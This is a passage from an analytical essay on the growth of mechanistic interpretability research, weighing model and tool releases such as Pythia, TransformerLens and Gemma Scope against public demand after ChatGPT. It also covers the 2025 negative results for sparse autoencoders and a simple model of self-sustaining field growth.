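| April 2023 | Pythia, from EleutherAI | Watching circuits form during training |
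| September and October 2023 | Sparse-autoencoder results on language models | Finding features without choosing in advance what to look for |
| 2023–2024 | Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, and the sae-lens library | Using sparse autoencoders that somebody else had trained |
| February to July 2024 | Gemma and Gemma 2, from Google, then Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders | Studying features in models of several billion parameters at little cost |

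TransformerLens, originally developed by Neel Nanda, filled a gap because most machine-learning software is built for training models rather than analyzing trained ones. Sawant and Krejčí credit it with making quick experiments possible without a large computing budget. But someone has to adapt the library to each type of model, as Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *MURANO*, so it also influences which models people study. For example, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment on GPT-2 small and Pythia and extends it to Llama 3.1, using the TransformerLens versions of all three models.

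Pythia let researchers study how circuits develop during training, because each model comes with 154 copies saved at different points. OpenAI had released only finished versions of GPT-2. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used the Pythia copies to follow circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after about two billion tokens of training. In the circuit that picks "Mary" over "John", individual heads sometimes changed function, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Although the Pythia models were free to download, the team left the two largest out of the circuit search because of the compute it required.

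Later releases extended this work to larger models. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 saved copies of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, along with the finished version. The number of attention heads that helped the model recall facts rose from 113 to 423 during training.

Methods also became faster, which is a supply-side driver of the field's growth. Sawant and Krejčí describe an algorithm that traces the "Mary and John" circuit through 50 examples in about five seconds on one graphics processor, compared with eight minutes for an older automatic method.

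Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to decades of work on sparse coding, including a well-known neuroscience paper from 1996. The basic idea is therefore too old to explain why the results on language models came in 2023. Researchers also needed enough computing power and a reason to use the idea, which the theory of superposition gave them in 2022. Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted an early report on sparse autoencoders on 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so they had almost certainly begun the work before it. Sparse autoencoders fit Rosenberg's conditions for a supply-side explanation fairly well, although superposition had become a pressing problem only because researchers had turned to language models.

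Some of the supply was a response to demand. EleutherAI designed Pythia for research on how language models develop. Meta and Google had commercial reasons to release Llama and Gemma, and competition after ChatGPT probably strengthened those reasons. These commercial releases are part of the boom's total effect, but they aren't evidence that more people wanted to understand the models.

### Which models researchers study

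If access shapes the research, papers should concentrate on models that are free, small and well supported by software. If demand shapes it, they should concentrate on widely used models or their closest substitutes.

The next table takes 28 circuit and feature papers cited in Rai and colleagues' review and sorts them by year of first appearance and main model. "Toy models" are small networks that researchers trained in order to study them.

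| Main model | 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Reading predictions from middle layers; locating facts; "Mary and John" | Comparing years; automatic circuit search; suppressing repeated words; gender bias | Neurons shared between models; testing whether circuits are faithful; features in attention layers | 10 |
| Toy models | Induction circuit; superposition | Modular addition (two papers); other group operations; completing code comments; sparse autoencoders | Finding paths in trees | 8 |
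| Pythia | – | Finding features with small probes; sparse autoencoders | Circuits built from features; circuits during training | 4 |
| Llama | – | Directions for truth | Arithmetic | 2 |
| Gemma | – | – | Gemma Scope | 1 |
| Companies' private models | Induction heads | Multiple-choice questions | Features in Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 9 | 28 |

GPT-2 and toy models account for 18 of the 28 papers, and Llama and Gemma for only three. In 2024, five years after its release, GPT-2 was still the main model in three of nine papers, including *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, which examines the features in GPT-2 small head by head. All three papers on private models came from employees of the companies that owned the models.

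The selection isn't random, because Rai and colleagues wrote their review for beginners, which favours classic examples, and the table includes only papers whose main model could be identified. Still, research on GPT-2 has continued well past the years in the table. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) studies how the model handles sentiment, and Bayat Makou's team tested new software on GPT-2 small in 2026. Other recent work uses only moderately larger models, such as those of about one billion parameters in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026).

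A much larger sample gives similar evidence. For *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax. BERT alone accounted for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT, GPT-2 and two close relatives of BERT together accounted for 62 per cent. The researchers attribute BERT's dominance partly to its early release, but also to its good performance and suitability for many kinds of question.

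Access clearly shapes the research, but demand may also drive it, because people can study a small model to understand a large one. Tigges and colleagues write that the capabilities of large models motivate much of the work on circuits, though researchers often do it on models unlike those in use. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a paper on language learning, compares GPT-2 small to the "guinea pigs or white mice" of biology, which researchers often study to learn about humans.

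The comparison with mice works only if results carry over to other models. Tigges's team found similar procedures in models of very different sizes, which supports this. But Rai and colleagues cite a study of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models. To explain why people did the research, though, we need to know whether they expected the results to carry over, not whether the results did.

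The choice between free models is more informative. BERT was available before GPT-2 and had a large research literature, so many people would have stayed with it if only access mattered. Graichen and colleagues found that most early work on syntax used BERT-style models, which read the text on both sides of a word, while GPT-style models, which predict the next token, dominated later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues begin *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) with ChatGPT. They leave out work on BERT and call many of its conclusions outdated. GPT-2 is small and old, but it has the same basic design as ChatGPT.

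Demand would produce this shift, but supply also contributed. Most of the prominent free models released from 2023 onwards were GPT-style, and TransformerLens was first written for GPT-style models. Researchers could separate the two influences by comparing models with similar size, licence and software support, and checking whether people prefer to study those that resemble the models in public use.

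Researchers also study GPT-2 because a great deal is already known about it, a reason that has little to do with access or public demand. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes 26 heads that a new method ought to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues used these to check their software, which correctly picked out three heads that copy the right name and two that work against it. But when they replaced the output of the three copying heads with its average, the model's preference for the right name rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, so this test did not show that the heads are necessary. Unresolved results like this give researchers another reason to return to the same model.

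### Releases or public attention

The choice of model shows how researchers work, but not how much their number has grown, because a popular new release may just draw people away from older models. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers in the year before a release and 120 in the year after, 50 of which use the new model. Papers on older models fall from 100 to 70, so at least 30 of the 50 probably replaced work that would have happened anyway. The release added at most 20 papers, and fewer if the field was already growing.

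Timing is the other check, because growth caused by easier supply should follow the release of models and tools, while growth caused by public demand should follow public attention. In 2023, ChatGPT was new, TransformerLens was available, and Llama and Pythia were released, but the number of interpretability preprints stayed on its earlier trend. If either public attention or free models made the field grow faster, the effect took more than a year to appear.

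The faster growth in 2024 and 2025 fits the sparse-autoencoder releases better than ChatGPT's release, which would require a lag of two years or more. In 2024, free software and trained autoencoders followed the first results, and a researcher who downloaded Gemma Scope that summer could easily have published a paper in 2025. This only slightly favours supply as the explanation for when growth sped up, because public attention continued after 2023 and the search terms used to count papers favour work on sparse autoencoders.

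Zheng and colleagues chart Google searches for "Attention Head" and "Model Interpretability", but these searches measure interest in the research, which may rise because there are more papers to read. Searches for ChatGPT would better measure the proposed cause, attention to language models. Researchers could compare monthly ChatGPT searches with monthly downloads of each model and library, allowing the same lag for both.

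The papers on syntax provide a useful comparison, because they had a boom of their own. Graichen and colleagues found that interest took off soon after BERT appeared, so a free model that few people outside the field had heard of was enough to set off a wave of research. The number of papers then peaked in 2022 and fell, although ChatGPT had just made language models famous. (The figures for 2025 stop in July.)

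Neither demand nor supply alone easily explains that fall. Interest in language models grew without a matching rise in interest in how they handle grammar, and the number of papers on syntax fell even though models and software were better and easier to get in 2024 than in 2022. Researchers probably moved on to other questions, such as how models reason or whether they are safe. Better access to models and software made many kinds of interpretability research easier, and what people wanted to know helped determine which kinds grew.

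### After the disappointing results

A successful method can attract people who want a topic they can publish on but have no particular interest in understanding language models. If sparse autoencoders caused most of the field's recent growth, that growth should have slowed once the method's results began to disappoint.

Rai and colleagues list several early doubts about sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders don't reproduce a model's activations exactly, they may miss rare features, and some of the features they find may reflect patterns in the text used to train the autoencoder rather than anything the model relies on. These doubts were mostly about whether the explanations were correct. In early 2025, several teams instead tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful by comparing them with much simpler methods.

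*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The paper also tested ways of detecting a concept in a text. One of the best was to subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and use the difference as a direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers trained under difficult conditions, such as having few examples or wrong labels. Sparse autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

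The most influential of these reports came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads and which had produced Gemma Scope. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests. A simple probe on the model's activations did better than one using sparse-autoencoder features, even on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team announced that it would give sparse-autoencoder research a lower priority.

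Other researchers replied that the tests had used the method badly or for the wrong purpose. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that some features respond to a concept in the input while others influence the output, and that only the second kind is useful for steering. Selecting those features made steering two to three times as effective. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accepted the negative results for concepts that researchers can name in advance, but argued that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because someone has to label examples for it first.

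The second reply is more convincing because it explains why the method did badly on these tasks and predicts where it should do well. But it gives sparse autoencoders a smaller role than many people hoped for in 2024.

Some of the field then turned to more practical goals. In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of "actionable" mechanistic interpretability, sorts papers by how they find a model component and what they then do to it. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They list pragmatic research as one of six approaches, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims at complete understanding.

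The available counts show no slowdown. Interpretability preprints grew 2.6-fold in 2025, the year the negative results appeared, and papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" at five main conferences rose from 27 to 100. The conference figure is weak evidence, however, because authors had submitted nearly all of those papers by May 2025. Many of the preprints must also have been under way before the negative results appeared. Criticism also adds to the number of papers, since the reports by Wu's and Kantamneni's teams and both replies to such findings are themselves papers about sparse autoencoders.

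Figures for 2026 would be a better test, but those published so far don't isolate mechanistic interpretability in a way that allows comparison with 2025. AI safety papers as a whole rose from 6.1 to 8.3 per cent of papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Authors submitted the later papers between September 2025 and early 2026, at least six months after the Google DeepMind report. Interest in AI safety evidently continued, though interpretability's share of it could have fallen.

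A full count for 2026, once available, should separate papers by method. If papers on sparse autoencoders decline and papers on other methods don't replace them, the field's output probably depended on that breakthrough. If researchers switch to probes, steering or some newer method and the total keeps growing, they presumably want something that any of these methods might provide.

Research on syntax suggests that researchers can abandon a popular method within a year or so. In 2022 the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing. Syntax studies that used probes on BERT-style models fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023, according to Graichen and colleagues, who suggest that growing awareness of the method's limits contributed to its wider decline. BERT was going out of fashion at the same time, so the critique can't explain the whole drop. There is no sign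 yet that researchers have abandoned mechanistic interpretability in this way.

### Growth that feeds itself

The field may also have kept growing because it had become large enough to sustain itself, with each newcomer making it easier for the next person to join. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues built their program on a library called nnterp, which is itself built on another called nnsight, and took their sparse-autoencoder tools from sae-lens. A student can now use all of these tools without having to write them. Reviews also make the field easier to enter. Rai and colleagues wrote theirs partly for new doctoral students who need a problem to work on, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point to the growing number of review articles as a sign of interest in the field.

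Self-feeding growth is a rival to demand, but it can also preserve the effects of demand long after the demand has gone. Suppose the number of papers P follows a simple rule:

P(next year) = 1.5 × P(this year) + D

D = 50 in the first year and 0 after that

The 1.5 stands for growth that comes from the field itself. D is the number of extra papers that a brief burst of public interest produces. Starting from 100 papers, the rule gives these results:

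| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with the burst of interest | 100 | 200 | 300 | 450 | 675 |
| Papers without it | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
| Difference | 0 | 50 | 75 | 112 | 169 |
| Difference as a share of growth since the start | – | 50% | 38% | 32% | 29% |

The burst lasts one year, but in year 4 the field still publishes 169 more papers than it would have without the burst. Anyone who interviewed that year's authors might find none who had joined because of public interest. The authors would mention a good supervisor, a useful library or an interesting paper, all of which might exist only because of the people who joined in year 1.

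The share of growth attributed to demand depends on how and when it is measured. By year 4 the field has grown by 575 papers, of which the burst directly produced 50, or 9 per cent. Removing the burst and all its consequences reduces the growth by 169 papers, or 29 per cent. The same calculation after year 1 would have given 50 per cent.

The shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Without self-feeding growth (replacing 1.5 by 1), the field would have gone from 100 papers to 150 and stayed there. Self-feeding growth therefore accounts for 525 of the 575 extra papers, or 91 per cent, by the same method that gives demand 29 per cent. These shares total 120 per cent because about 119 papers needed both causes and are counted in each share. There is no meaningful way to divide those papers between the two causes.

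Easier supply has the same effect if it raises the growth factor. A software library that lets each researcher train more students helps more in a field that many people have just joined, and those newcomers achieve more with the library than they would without it.

No field can keep growing by half every year, because mentors, money and good problems run short. If the number of papers would eventually level off at the same point with or without the burst, the burst only gets the field there sooner, and the difference between the two rows shrinks to zero. But the limit may rise, and the difference may last, if the early newcomers persuade universities to create permanent posts. Anyone estimating the boom's effect on interpretability therefore has to specify the year and state which tools, releases and people the field would still have had without the boom.
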